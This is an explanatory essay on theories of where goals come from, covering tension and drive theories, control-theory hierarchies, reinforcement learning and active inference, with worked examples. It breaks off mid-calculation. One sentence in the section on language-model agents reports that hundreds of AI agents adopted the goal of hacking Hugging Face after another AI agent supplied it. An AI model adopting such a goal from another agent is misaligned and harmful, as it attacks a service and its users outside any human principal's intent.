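# Where Goals Come From: Mismatch, Survival and External Supply in Minds and Artificial Agents

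## What it means to ask where a goal comes from

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent's behaviour serves to bring about or keep. An animal searching for food has one, and so does a person saving for a house. Engineers also describe guided missiles and flight-booking programs as having goals. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked how agents come to have their goals. The question is also a practical one for people who build artificial agents, because they want to know in advance what their systems will pursue.

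The answers fall into three groups. Mismatch theories hold that a goal arises when what an agent perceives differs from what it expects, and this difference produces an urge to remove it. They include psychological theories of tension and more recent theories in which brains act to make their predictions come true.

A living thing must keep its temperature, blood sugar and other bodily variables within limits or die. According to survival theories, its goals derive, directly or indirectly, from that need.

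According to theories of external supply, an agent's goals come from outside it, from evolution, a designer, a reward signal or an instruction. The agent may find ingenious ways to pursue a goal, but something else gave it that goal or set the standard from which it learned the goal.

### Why the heater runs and why the dial reads 20

If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a room at 17, the heater comes on. A sensor measures the air temperature, a comparator subtracts it from the setting, and a switch responds to the difference. The three-degree gap explains why the heater is running, but not why the setting is 20, since the gap would be the same with the setting at 15 and the room at 12. Somebody chose the setting, perhaps with the gas bill or a baby in mind, and the comparator does not explain that choice.

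An agent's reference state is the state it compares with what it perceives. When this is a fixed value of a regulated variable, it is called a set point. The difference between the reference state and the perceived state is a discrepancy, here 20 − 17 = 3 degrees. In *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, the physicist and engineer William T. Powers (1993) warned behavioural scientists that "input" in engineers' diagrams of such systems means the reference, which the system's user sets, and not a stimulus reaching the senses, as they would naturally assume.

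Living controllers differ from machines in who can directly change their goals. Gary Cziko's chapter *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* compares a car's cruise control with a human driver, both with a reference level of 65 miles per hour. At 70, both ease off the fuel, whether a slope or a tailwind caused the excess. But the driver has no buttons for changing his reference level, as the cruise control does. A speed-limit sign or a complaining passenger can reach him only through his senses, and he may ignore either. Cziko infers that human reference levels originate somewhere inside the brain. This does not yet explain how the brain acquired them.

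Theories of goal origin often fail to separate three questions: what makes a state a goal at all (constitution), what makes a goal active at a given moment (activation), and what determines which goal it is (content). These are easy to distinguish in the thermostat. Its wiring makes the heater depend on the setting, the three-degree gap between the setting and the room temperature turns the heater on, and a person chose the setting.

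Philosophers have mostly addressed what constitutes a goal by asking what constitutes a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports that the most widely held view is that a desire is a disposition to act. On this view, to desire tea is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to produce tea. Other philosophers hold that the essential feature of desiring something is taking pleasure in the prospect of it, its appearing good, or the role its representation plays in reward-based learning. Without the reference to belief in the action-based view, a woman disposed to stutter would count as desiring to stutter. The reference to belief also excludes thermostats, unless one is willing to credit them with beliefs.

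Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, treats agency as a matter of degree, with the thermostat low on the scale, the chess engine higher, and human beings, who choose and revise goals over decades, higher still. Rewiring the thermostat shows how little agency it has. If an electrician connects it to a cooling unit, a cold room switches the cooling on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat never switches it off. An agent that kept reaching its target after such rewiring would need some model of what its actions do.

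It is disputed whether there is any fact of the matter here. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness, only a degree of fit between a formal model and the system it models. Some researchers infer goals from behaviour and others probe for them inside a trained network, but both have to assume that goals can be listed beforehand. Neither approach can easily distinguish a goal from a more finely specified version of it. This is a fair point, but we can still ask where a goal comes from. Describing the thermostat as aiming at 20 fits better than describing it as aiming at 15 because of where the dial is set.

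*Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) gives a narrower definition from robotics: a goal is a set of equally acceptable world states that an agent, in a certain situation, desires to achieve by its own action. Sunny weather does not count as a goal under this definition because the agent cannot bring it about. Neither does "more reward", because there is no amount of reward at which the agent would be finished.

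A goal can persist without being active. A heater set to 20 degrees turns off when the room reaches 20, but the setting stays the same. Philosophers make a similar distinction between standing and occurrent desires. In the encyclopedia's example, Ben wants a new pair of skates for two or three months, but for most of that time the desire is at the back of his mind. Rolf and Asada propose that a context (something sensed, an internal state, or a signal from another part of the system) selects which goal to follow at a given moment, and that any one subsystem has at most one active goal at a time.

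Marvin Minsky's *Difference-Engines* describes a machine driven only by differences between the actual and the desired situation. Each difference arouses a subagent, which acts to shrink it. Allen Newell, C. J. Shaw and Herbert Simon first studied machines of this kind in the late 1950s. The machine includes a description of the desired situation from the start.

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. In his example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor at all. For the heater, a cold night is a triggering cause, while the electrician wiring it and someone setting the dial are structuring causes.

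The content of a goal is easiest to explain when the goal serves another. A parent who wants the baby warm, and believes that 20 degrees will do it, comes to want 20 degrees. There is far less agreement about how people come to want things for their own sake, such as a Columbus Blue Jackets win at ice hockey, which nobody is born wanting. One proposal in the encyclopedia, from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, is that these desires form through association. A small child wants a dry bottom and a full stomach, and its mother's presence regularly comes before both, so reward-based learning makes the child want her presence for its own sake.

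This explains one want by two earlier ones, whose origins also need explaining. Explanations based on bodily needs have the same problem. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) observe that theories deriving reward from the body's set points ultimately rely on evolution to explain those set points.

Some disputes about the origin of goals are therefore between claims that conflict less than they seem to. Thirst can come from both a loss of body water and natural selection, because losing water activates the goal and selection explains why animals regulate water at all. A mismatch theory can correctly explain what activates a goal without explaining the goal's content.

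### Two senses of "expect"

Mismatch theories depend heavily on the word "expect", which can mean to forecast or to require. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of someone who expects that another recession is on the horizon. This person forecasts a recession but does not require one.

A landlord may hold both kinds of expectation about the same rent payment. She expects it on the first of the month because the lease requires it, but after a year with this tenant she also expects it to arrive on about the ninth. If she hasn't been paid by the second, the tenant has already let her down, but nothing has contradicted her forecast. If the money arrives on the fourth, it is three days late under the lease and about five days earlier than she predicted.

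The five days are a prediction error, the difference between what an agent predicted and what it then observed. The three days are a discrepancy. An ordinary thermostat has discrepancies but no prediction errors, because it predicts nothing. A more elaborate thermostat might predict that the room would reach 18 degrees by seven o'clock and then measure 17. Its prediction error would be one degree, and if the dial were set to 20, its discrepancy would be three degrees. A better model of the house would reduce future prediction errors, while heating the room would reduce the discrepancy.

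Tension is an internal condition, produced by a discrepancy, that pushes the agent to act until it is gone. Neither number is itself such a push. For example, a landlord who doesn't mind late rent has the discrepancy without the tension.

Philosophers call one difference between beliefs and desires "direction of fit". A belief should change to match the world, while a desire calls for changing the world. A landlord whose forecast turns out wrong corrects the forecast, but when the rent doesn't arrive, she phones the tenant rather than correcting the lease. Elizabeth Anscombe's well-known illustration is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list won't fix it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine,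 the mistake is in the record.

The metaphor's meaning is less settled. *A State of Besire* (2021) contrasts two readings. On Michael Smith's causal reading, a belief tends to lapse when the believer perceives that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to persist. Sergio Tenenbaum's reading is normative and depends on the different aims appropriate to theoretical and practical reasoning.

Smith's test can be applied to a thermostat. If someone opens a window, the sensor's reading falls with the room's temperature, but the setting stays the same. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* describes Dretske using the thermostat in much this way. The registered temperature is the cognitive, belief-like factor, and the desired temperature is the conative, desire-like one. The furnace starts only when the registered temperature is below the desired one.

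Several theories of goals try to explain requiring an outcome as a form of predicting it. Levine summarizes their central idea as "a goal is a prediction the agent works to make true." His example is a creature that assigns nearly all its probability to a body temperature of 37 degrees, so it finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. But the mathematics he presents uses separate distributions for the observations the agent forecasts and the observations it would like to receive. A single formalism can therefore cover belief and desire without making them the same state, and a theory that equates them needs further argument.

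### Learning from reward and predicting text

Much of the evidence from machines concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the agent finds itself in a state s, takes an action, and receives a reward r, a number that tells the learning system how good the last step was. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks actions. The value of a state, V(s), is the total future reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counted for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Many algorithms learn values from the temporal-difference error,

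δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the next state. Suppose the agent values its present state at 5, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a state it values at 6. With γ = 0.9 the error is 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4. Things have gone better than predicted, and the algorithm raises V(s) by some fraction of 1.4.

This is a prediction error in the forecasting sense, and it does not measure the distance to anything desired. An agent that correctly predicts a dismal future has zero error.

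Standard theory in reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that maximising expected cumulative reward can express any goal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) explains that a task designer typically specifies the reward beforehand. For chess, it can be as simple as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield) points out that reinforcement learning describes how rewards shape behaviour but not where the reward function came from. In its example of a self-driving car, a researcher writes the function by hand, assigning benefits for a quick arrival and penalties for breaking traffic laws, but an animal in the wild has no researcher to do this.

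A language model is a neural network, a function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and training lowers the average of −log p for the tokens that came next. The value of −log p is 1.39 for a token the model gave a probability of one quarter, and 0.69 for one it gave a probability of one half. Up to this point, the model "expects" a token only in the sense that a forecaster does. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, satisfy human preferences, and earn reward on mathematics and programming problems, and often to have a certain character.

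An agent built on a language model runs the model in a loop. Software carries out the actions the model writes, such as a web search or a piece of code, and returns the results as new text. This lets the system work through a long task, whereas the first chatbots stopped after one reply. The agent's goal might come partly from the text on which developers first trained the model, from the rewards used in later training, or from the instruction it is given. That instruction can come from another AI agent rather than a person. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that another AI agent had supplied the goal.

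## Psychological theories of tension and drive reduction

According to the older mismatch theories in psychology, people and animals feel discomfort when they lack something, and this discomfort makes them act. A heater also responds to a gap, turning on at 17 degrees when it is set to 20, but it feels no discomfort.

The philosopher John Locke gave an early version of the tension-reduction theory in "Of Power", a chapter of his seventeenth-century *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He had at first accepted the common opinion that the will follows the greatest good a person has in view. He later decided that uneasiness moves the will, usually the most pressing uneasiness of the moment. A man may agree that plenty is better than poverty, but he does nothing to escape poverty while he is content with it. A drunkard knows that he is losing his health and his estate, and between bouts he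 resolves to stop. But at his usual drinking hour he grows uneasy without his companions and his drink, and he goes to the tavern.

The contented poor man has a discrepancy without tension, so he stays where he is. The drunkard has two discrepancies and acts on the one that hurts now, although he ranks the other higher. These examples are good evidence for Locke's view that desire is a kind of uneasiness, because any theory of goals has to explain why people so often know what would be better for them and don't pursue it. If Locke is right, a good that causes no uneasiness doesn't move people to act.

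### Hull: need, drive and habit

Locke also noticed that each trip to the tavern makes the next one more likely. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), the American psychologist Clark Hull based a theory of motivation and learning on the same two factors, discomfort and habit.

Suppose a rat has gone a day without food. Its body needs fuel, and this need produces a drive, which *Hull's Theory* describes as an uncomfortable state that the animal tries to eliminate. The drive makes the rat active, so it sniffs, climbs, scratches at the walls of its cage and eventually leans on a lever that releases a pellet. Eating the pellet reduces the drive, and this reduction is the reinforcement that strengthens the connection between the rat's situation and the response it had just made. When the rat is next hungry in that cage, it presses the lever sooner.

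The theory explains the rat's behaviour without assuming foresight or a mental image of a pellet. The drop in drive that ends one search also shapes the next, so after enough meals the rat's behaviour is organised around getting pellets. Hull could therefore explain some of a goal's content as well as its activation, because rats come to work for whatever has reduced their drives before.

Hull wanted numbers too. As the encyclopedia entry *Hull, Clark L* reports, he believed that a clear formulation, even a wrong one, would lead to the right one faster than a vague statement that nobody could refute. His basic formula for the strength of the tendency to make a particular response to a particular stimulus was

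E = H × D,

where H is the strength of the habit and D is the drive. If H is 0.8 and D is 0.5, E is 0.4. After a large meal D is close to zero and so is E, although the rat has forgotten nothing. A starving rat that has never met a lever has a high D, but its H for pressing is zero and it doesn't press either. Had Hull added the two quantities, a full rat would go on pressing from habit alone. He later multiplied in K, for the incentive value of the reward on offer, and V, for the intensity of the stimulus. With K in the formula, a large reward produces a stronger tendency than a small one at the same level of hunger, so Hull himself did not leave everything to the push of discomfort.

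D in this formula is a general drive that determines how vigorously the animal acts. Hunger and thirst both add to it, and it strengthens whatever habits the situation calls up. Which action the animal takes depends largely on its history of reinforcement, because each need has its own internal stimulus, such as a dry mouth, and the animal has learned different responses to different stimuli.

Many human goals have no direct connection to a bodily need. Hull and his followers tried to explain these goals with secondary drives, which people acquire by conditioning. Money is the usual example, since having it has so often preceded relief from hunger or cold. But a well-fed, rested person will also spend money and energy to be frightened on fairground rides. No bodily shortage drives him there, and he comes away more aroused than he was at home. One can postulate a need for excitement, but then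 "need" no longer refers to anything a physiologist could measure independently of the behaviour. Animals that explore when they lack nothing raise the same difficulty.

### Lewin and Festinger: tension without a bodily need

The German psychologist Kurt Lewin had already developed a theory of tension that did not depend on bodily needs, published in 1926 as *Vorsatz, Wille und Bedürfnis* ("Intention, Will and Need"). Hardly any American psychologists knew of it when Brown described Lewin's research to them three years later in *The Methods of Kurt Lewin in the Psychology of Action and Affection*.

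Lewin's best-known example is a person who puts a letter in her pocket, intending to post it. She passes a mailbox, remembers the letter and drops it in, then walks past the next mailbox without a thought. Psychologists of the time would have said that she posted the letter because forming the intention had linked mailboxes with posting in her mind, so that seeing a mailbox triggered the act. But if that were so, the second mailbox should affect her at least as much as the first, because she has just practised the response.

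Lewin argued that when a woman intends to post a letter, her intention creates a tension, which he called a quasi-need. The tension lasts until the intention is fulfilled, and meanwhile it draws her to mailboxes, much as hunger would draw her to food. Posting the letter removes the tension, and the remaining mailboxes lose their pull. They also lose it if a friend offers to post the letter for her, even though she hasn't used a mailbox. If the pull came from an association between mailboxes and posting, it would continue after the friend's offer.

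Lewin's theory of tension came partly from Freud, who held that when a wish is blocked, it persists and the person seeks a substitute satisfaction. Lewin replaced the repressed wish with a conscious intention, which an experimenter can produce by giving someone a task. His students then interrupted people's tasks to see whether the tension remained.

A quasi-need can attach to anything a person is able to intend, such as finishing a crossword or returning a library book, which removes the main limit on Hull's theory. But while the discomfort of Hull's rat leads to its goal, the tension of Lewin's letter-writer results from her intention to write. Her tension therefore explains why she keeps the goal and when she drops it, but not why she adopted it. Lewin's answer was that quasi-needs draw on genuine needs. How strongly an intention affects someone depends on the needs behind it, and very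 little on how solemnly she resolved to carry it out. A person who promises to write to a dull acquaintance may firmly intend to do it and forget by the evening.

Leon Festinger, a former student of Lewin, described a tension that comes from conflict between a person's own beliefs rather than from a bodily shortage or an unfinished task. In his theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), two things a person believes or knows are dissonant when the opposite of one follows from the other, as when a man knows that he smokes and also that smoking is dangerous. Dissonance is uncomfortable, and it is greater when the matter is important to the person. Festinger compared it to hunger because both lead to activity that reduces them.

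The smoker can reduce the dissonance by giving up smoking, coming to doubt the medical evidence, or finding a benefit that offsets the harm, for example that cigarettes keep his weight down. Unlike a thermostat, which can close its gap only by changing the room's temperature, he can change either his behavior or his beliefs. The size of the tension does not determine which he will change. Festinger thought that the element more resistant to change would stay, which for a heavy smoker is often the smoking.

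Dissonance is probably the clearest case in this group of tension creating a goal that the person did not have before. A smoker who has just read that smoking causes lung cancer may start looking for articles that question the link. But the conflict between his smoking and what he has read will trouble him only if he cares about his health or about being a sensible person.

### From discomfort to feedback loops

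In 1960 George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed a version of this kind of theory that did not rely on discomfort. They borrowed from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and proposed that the basic unit of behaviour is a loop with four stages: test, operate, test, exit. A carpenter driving in a nail looks to see whether the head is flush with the wood (test). If it sticks up, he hits it (operate) and looks again (test). He repeats this until the head is flush, then moves on (exit). The operate stage can itself consist of smaller loops, in which he tests whether the hammer is up or down and then lifts or swings it.

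William Powers developed the nesting furthest, in a book of 1973. Only the lowest of his loops act on muscles. The output of every other loop sets the reference states of loops below it. Powers distinguished nine levels, from the intensity of single sensations up to a person's conception of what she is like as a whole. Three from the middle are enough to follow a woman who is writing a letter of condolence to a friend:

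| Level | Reference state | What she perceives | What the discrepancy produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | A finished letter | A greeting and half a sentence | The next word becomes the reference for the level below |
| Sequence | The word "sorry", letter by letter | "sor" | A second "r" becomes the reference for the level below |
| Configuration | The pen where the second "r" begins | The pen two millimetres too far left | Muscles move the hand to the right |

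If somebody bumps the table while a woman is writing a letter, the pen jumps and the lowest loop corrects it, while the reference states for the word and the letter stay the same. If the pen runs dry, she may move to a keyboard, which changes every reference state for her hand but not the one for the letter. Powers could therefore explain how people reach the same end through different movements each time, which had puzzled psychologists who thought of behaviour as a set of responses.

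It also gives a definite meaning to the question of where a goal comes from, at least for most goals. She aims to move the pen two millimetres to the right so that she can add another "r" to "sorry", and she aims to write "sorry" because it belongs in the letter. She is writing the letter because she holds the principle of standing by her friends, which is one level higher. The higher loops generate the lower goals as needed and replace them within a second or so, so nobody has to give them to her one by one.

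People feel little of this. The psychologist Jeffrey Vancouver, in *Response to Bandura*, points out that control theory, as psychologists call this family of models, does not require people to perceive their discrepancies, since much of what feedback loops do happens outside awareness. The woman feels no unease about two millimetres. Control theory replaces Locke's uneasiness and Hull's drive with an error signal, so it needs another explanation of why falling short sometimes hurts.

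Charles Carver and Michael Scheier explained feeling by adding a second feedback loop. The chapter *Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior* separates the hierarchy of loops that guides action from another set that creates and reduces feeling. The second set monitors how fast the first is closing its discrepancy and compares that speed with the rate of progress the person finds acceptable. The person experiences the difference as feeling. If v is the actual rate of progress and v* the acceptable one, the feeling has the sign of v − v*.

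If the woman would be satisfied with ten lines in half an hour, she is frustrated at four lines and pleased, perhaps even relieved, at fifteen. How much of the letter remains does not directly affect how she feels. Someone who has forty pages of a thesis left to write, but is getting through them faster than he had hoped, should feel better than someone who has been stuck on the last paragraph since Monday. This sounds right. It also means that, on Carver and Scheier's account, a person can want something badly, be very far from it and still feel fine, whereas Locke linked the desire for an absent good to the pain of lacking it.

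These feelings then affect her behaviour. Progress slower than the reference speed prompts her to try harder or give the goal higher priority. If progress is faster, she can ease off and attend to something else for a while. If she comes to doubt that she can succeed, she may reduce her effort or abandon the goal, usually with some sadness.

In *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory*, the psychologist Edwin Locke (1991) objected that Carver and Scheier had deduced this second loop from unstated premises instead of drawing it from data. He thought that satisfaction depends on how performance compares with the goal itself, and that speed matters because it affects whether people expect to reach the goal. On Carver and Scheier's account, someone who is exactly on target should feel nothing in particular, while Edwin Locke expected that person to be at least minimally satisfied.

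### Why people set themselves harder goals

A runner trains for months to run ten kilometres in 50 minutes, and she does it. The discrepancy between her goal and her performance is now zero, which is the point at which a thermostat switches the heater off. If she had happened to finish in 48 minutes, she would probably set herself a new target of 47, whereas a simple feedback loop aimed at 50 would have her slow down next time.

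In *Social Cognitive Theory of Self-Regulation*, Albert Bandura (1991) objected to feedback models mainly because a system that only removes discrepancies does nothing once it has matched its standard. He thought it would go round in circles. Such a system also could not start until feedback showed a shortfall, whereas people who adopt a goal put in more effort before they have any feedback. In *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication*, he called discrepancy reduction only half the story, and not necessarily the more interesting half. In his own account, people first create a discrepancy by adopting a standard they value, then estimate what it will take to reach it, and only then use feedback to adjust their effort. After succeeding, those who believe strongly in their own abilities generally raise the standard and repeat the process.

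Edwin Locke argued that people do not usually behave as they would if removing tension were their main motive. The easiest course would then be to lower each goal to whatever they had already achieved or, better still, to have no goals, so that any performance would be as good as any other.

Control theorists had an answer to both men. Klein (1991), in *Control Theory and Understanding Motivated Behavior*, agreed that control begins with the choice of a goal, and explained that choice by a higher-level goal. In his example, a salesperson with a quota of $100,000 for the quarter sells only $20,000 in the first month. To make up the shortfall, she aims to sell $40,000 in each of the remaining months, and decides to contact ten new prospects a week to do so. Her new monthly target is twice what she sold in the first month, so she has created a large discrepancy at the monthly level in order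 to reduce the one at the quarterly level.

This also explains why people don't always close a gap by lowering the goal. The salesperson could eliminate her shortfall at once by cutting the quota to $60,000, but she needs to meet the full quota to earn a merit bonus, which she wants to use to buy a house for her family. Cutting the quota would therefore leave her short of several higher goals. According to Klein, people give up a goal when they find another way to achieve its purpose, or when they conclude that it is out of reach.

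The runner fits the same pattern if she wants to join a team that requires a time of 45 minutes or faster. Her 50-minute target was a step towards that, and once she reaches it, a higher loop sets the next target. She fits even if she has no final time in mind, because, as Carver and Scheier point out, a reference state can be a process, like travelling across Europe or bringing up children. If her higher reference state is steady improvement, she has to move her target after every success, just as a driver holding a steady 65 miles an hour has to keep changing his position on the road.

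So a feedback hierarchy can produce harder goals after success. Bandura partly conceded this, allowing that an executive system placed above the feedback loop could keep raising or lowering the standards. But he insisted that such a system would need to anticipate, judge its own abilities and react to its performance with satisfaction or discontent, which would make it much like his own theory. The argument went on for decades. Bandura and Edwin Locke restated the objection in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), and Vancouver published replies in 2005 and 2012.

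The reply is stronger when there is independent evidence for the higher goal. The salesperson's bonus exists whether or not she raises her monthly target, and one could ask her about it beforehand. The runner's "steady improvement" is a weaker explanation if the only evidence for it is that she keeps setting harder targets. Bandura makes this complaint about a different theory, in which psychologists infer a motive to achieve from people's striving and then use the motive to explain the striving. A control theorist who assumes a higher loop for every new goal has the same problem.

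People do not always raise their targets. Klein observes that they often call a result good enough and turn to something else, and that researchers would hardly have needed to assign challenging goals in their studies if everyone set them naturally. But *Prevalence and prediction of positive discrepancy creation* found that people who could choose how many problems to attempt quite often aimed above their past performance, even after long practice. An adequate theory has to predict which will occur. Klein argues that this depends on the person's other goals, while Bandura argues that it depends largely on how capable the person believes they are, and both explanations can be true of the same person.

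The reply fails at the top of the hierarchy. The salesperson keeps her quota to earn the bonus, and wants the bonus to provide for her family, but no higher loop holds the goal of providing for her family in place. If she found that goal hard to meet, she could lower it without creating a discrepancy at any higher level. Edwin Locke's question then applies again. If all she wants is to be rid of discrepancies, why doesn't she lower it? Klein grants that control theory may have no satisfactory explanation of where the highest principles come from, and adds that other theories of work motivation have none either. That is a fair defence against rival theories, but it leaves the origin of these goals open.

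Powers suggested that people inherit reference states for bodily variables, and that when these variables stray too far, a separate process makes random changes to the hierarchy until the variables return. Bandura thought that children learn standards from the way adults react to their behaviour, from direct teaching and from watching how others judge themselves, and that they combine this often contradictory material into standards of their own. Bandura's account implies that the woman who writes to her bereaved friend learned loyalty from people who practised or praised it. Powers's account allows that she might have come to loyalty in any number of ways, and kept it because a life arranged around it also kept her fed, warm and safe.

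## Goals as predictions in predictive processing

Control theorists could trace the movements of a pen up to a principle such as loyalty, but they had trouble explaining the principle. Supporters of predictive processing try to explain goals at every level as predictions. On their theory, brains perceive and act by reducing prediction error, weighting each error by its estimated reliability. If this is right, an agent's goals have the same source as some of its predictions. That source ought to be easier to explain, since everybody learns to predict things.

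Predictive processing began as an account of perception. Each level of the brain's sensory hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below it, and only the mismatches travel upwards. Someone who glimpses a green curve in a fruit bowl and guesses that it is an apple expects more green and more curve beside it. If she sees a narrow neck instead, the mismatch changes her guess to a pear. She can also reduce her uncertainty by picking the fruit up and turning it round. Active inference, a mathematical framework developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, covers both responses. An agent revises its model to fit its observations, and it also acts to make its observations match those its model predicts or prefers.

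### How a prediction moves an arm

Suppose a woman in a meeting wants to raise her hand. On the usual view, her brain sends commands to her muscles. According to active inference, it instead predicts the sensations she would get from her muscles and joints if the hand were already up. The hand is on the table, so the prediction is false.

In *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, Van de Cruys describes how the prediction then breaks down into more specific ones as it descends to the spinal cord, where neurons compare them with signals from sensors in the muscles. The mismatch sets off a reflex arc, a short nerve circuit like the one behind the knee jerk, and the muscles contract until the signals match the predictions.

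The brain could also remove the error by correcting the false prediction. Whether it acts or corrects the prediction depends on precision, the estimated reliability of a signal. Suppose the brain predicts that the arm is at 90 degrees and the sensory signal indicates 0. A Bayesian estimate averages the two, weighting each by its precision. If the prediction has a precision of 9 and the sensory signal a precision of 1, the estimate is (9 × 90 + 1 × 0)/10 = 81 degrees. The prediction hardly shifts, and a large, heavily weighted error remains for the muscles to remove. With the precisions swapped, the estimate is 9 degrees. The brain has then largely accepted that the arm is on the table, and little error remains to drive movement.

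To move the arm, the brain has to treat a false prediction of its position as more reliable than a true sensory report, which would be a mistake in ordinary forecasting. The predicted position resembles the landlord's expectation in the lease rather than her other expectation about the rent, because when it doesn't match the facts, the facts change to fit it.

Van de Cruys extends the mechanism to the body's internal state. If the brain raises the temperature it expects, the body is colder than expected and shivers.

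### Stubborn predictions in place of desires

Many philosophers accept the view, which they trace to David Hume, that action requires both a belief and a desire, and that only the desire motivates. A man who believes there is beer in the fridge will stay on the sofa unless he also wants a beer. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that researchers use the name "predictive processing" for two theories, only one of which conflicts with this view.

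According to the conflicting theory, optimistic predictive processing, agents predict outcomes that are good for them, such as a full stomach, steady blood sugar and a body temperature of about 37 degrees, and contrary evidence barely changes these predictions. A hungry woman's brain predicts a full stomach, the signals from her stomach contradict it, and eating removes the error. She needs no separate desire for food. But she does need to expect that she can find food around her, even when there is none, so her picture of the world has to be systematically too optimistic.

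The philosopher Andy Clark defends a version of this theory in which a desire is a prediction of what the agent would observe if it acted in a certain way, and the desire's motivating force is the precision of that prediction. On this view, beliefs and desires differ in degree and timescale but are one kind of mental state, not two as Hume held.

Van de Cruys traces the stubborn predictions to two sources. Evolution supplied the ones about the body, since animals that did not keep to these states died out. Experience adds the rest, because on his view a reward is just a state that the agent has come to expect. This explains why people feel uneasy when something interrupts a routine they never particularly enjoyed, and it suggests how a person could acquire a goal through repetition alone.

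But people also want things they have never had. Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw asked whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket, since she has no reason to expect wealth. Van de Cruys replied that she has many predictions at different levels, and that she never stopped expecting to eat well and provide for her family. This is a reasonable description of her, but decades of hunger would have changed an ordinary forecast, while her expectation persisted as a desire would.

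In a simulation published in 2009, Friston and colleagues first showed an agent the correct sequence of movements without letting it intervene. Once it had learned to expect that sequence, they let it act, and it made its observations follow the sequence. The agent's goal was a prediction, but the content of that prediction came from the demonstration.

Junker and colleagues raise several difficulties for the optimistic version, including the philosopher Colin Klein's objection that predictions that drive action must resist revision and yet change when an agent learns, say, that its water is contaminated. At lunchtime, the prediction of a full stomach also has to become more precise than the prediction of a finished report, and a theory without desires has to explain this change without a little person inside who decides what matters now. Their other example is a donkey midway between two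 equally attractive bales of hay. If both predictions are equally precise, nothing in the theory selects one. This objection seems weaker, since random noise in a nervous system would break the tie and the donkey would eat, even if, as Junker and colleagues answer, the noise would mean the options were never truly equal.

### Scoring plans by expected free energy

In 2015 Friston and colleagues published a model with a different structure, which Junker and colleagues call preference predictive processing. Here the agent compares policies, which in this literature are sequences of actions, and gives each one a score called its expected free energy. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, write it as risk plus ambiguity:

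G(π) = D_KL[Q(o|π) ‖ P_C(o)] + E_Q(s|π)[H(P(o|s))].

The risk is the term before the plus sign. Q(o|π) is the probability that the agent gives to an observation o if it follows policy π, and P_C(o) is the probability of o in the agent's preferences. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the preferred ones. It is the sum of Q × ln(Q/P_C) over all possible observations, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

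Ambiguity is the uncertainty the agent would still have about its observations if it knew the true state of the world, s. H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, and E averages it over the states that the agent expects to reach. Suppose a person is looking for milk in a fridge that holds one carton, either milk or juice. With the light on, she might read the label correctly 95 times in 100, which gives an entropy of 0.20 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). In the dark she can only guess, and the entropy is 0.69 nats. A lower score makes a policy more probable, so if everything else is equal she turns on the light.

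Junker and colleagues argue that the preferences in this model work like desires. Standard versions keep three separate tables. Table A holds what the agent expects to observe in each state, B holds how its actions change the state, and C holds which observations it prefers. Suppose C lists red as the preferred observation, and the agent explores a world in which everything is blue. It updates A until it confidently expects blue everywhere, while C stays the same. The agent now expects blue but still wants red, and it would choose any policy predicted to lead to a little red.

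Friston and his co-authors describe these preferences as prior beliefs about what the agent will encounter, and in a 2022 textbook they present this as replacing value with belief. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in Bayesian mathematics means only a probability distribution, which can serve as a belief or a desire depending on how the agent uses it. They seem to be right, because if the preference for red were a belief about what the agent would see, the blue world would have refuted it.

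An active-inference agent perceives and learns by minimising variational free energy, a workable stand-in for surprise. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten and van de Laar (2026) prove that minimising this quantity also produces planning by expected free energy, plus a term for complexity, if the agent's model includes suitable priors that favour gaining information. Perceiving and planning can therefore be one kind of calculation. But the expected free energy still depends on which outcomes the agent prefers, so using a single calculation does not turn those preferences into forecasts.

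### Why not sit in a dark room?

An agent that wanted only to avoid prediction error could apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there. It would predict darkness and silence and never be wrong. Critics argue that animals must want something other than accurate predictions, since they don't live like this.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Clark give the usual reply, which is that the dark room soon stops matching what a living body expects. After a day inside, the occupant is hungry and thirsty. Because it expects to be fed, its hunger is a large and growing prediction error.

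Expected free energy gives this reply numbers. Suppose the agent's preferences give food a probability of 0.9 and no food a probability of 0.1. If it stays, it is certain to get no food, and the risk is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats. If it leaves, it finds food with a chance of 0.6, and the risk is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31.

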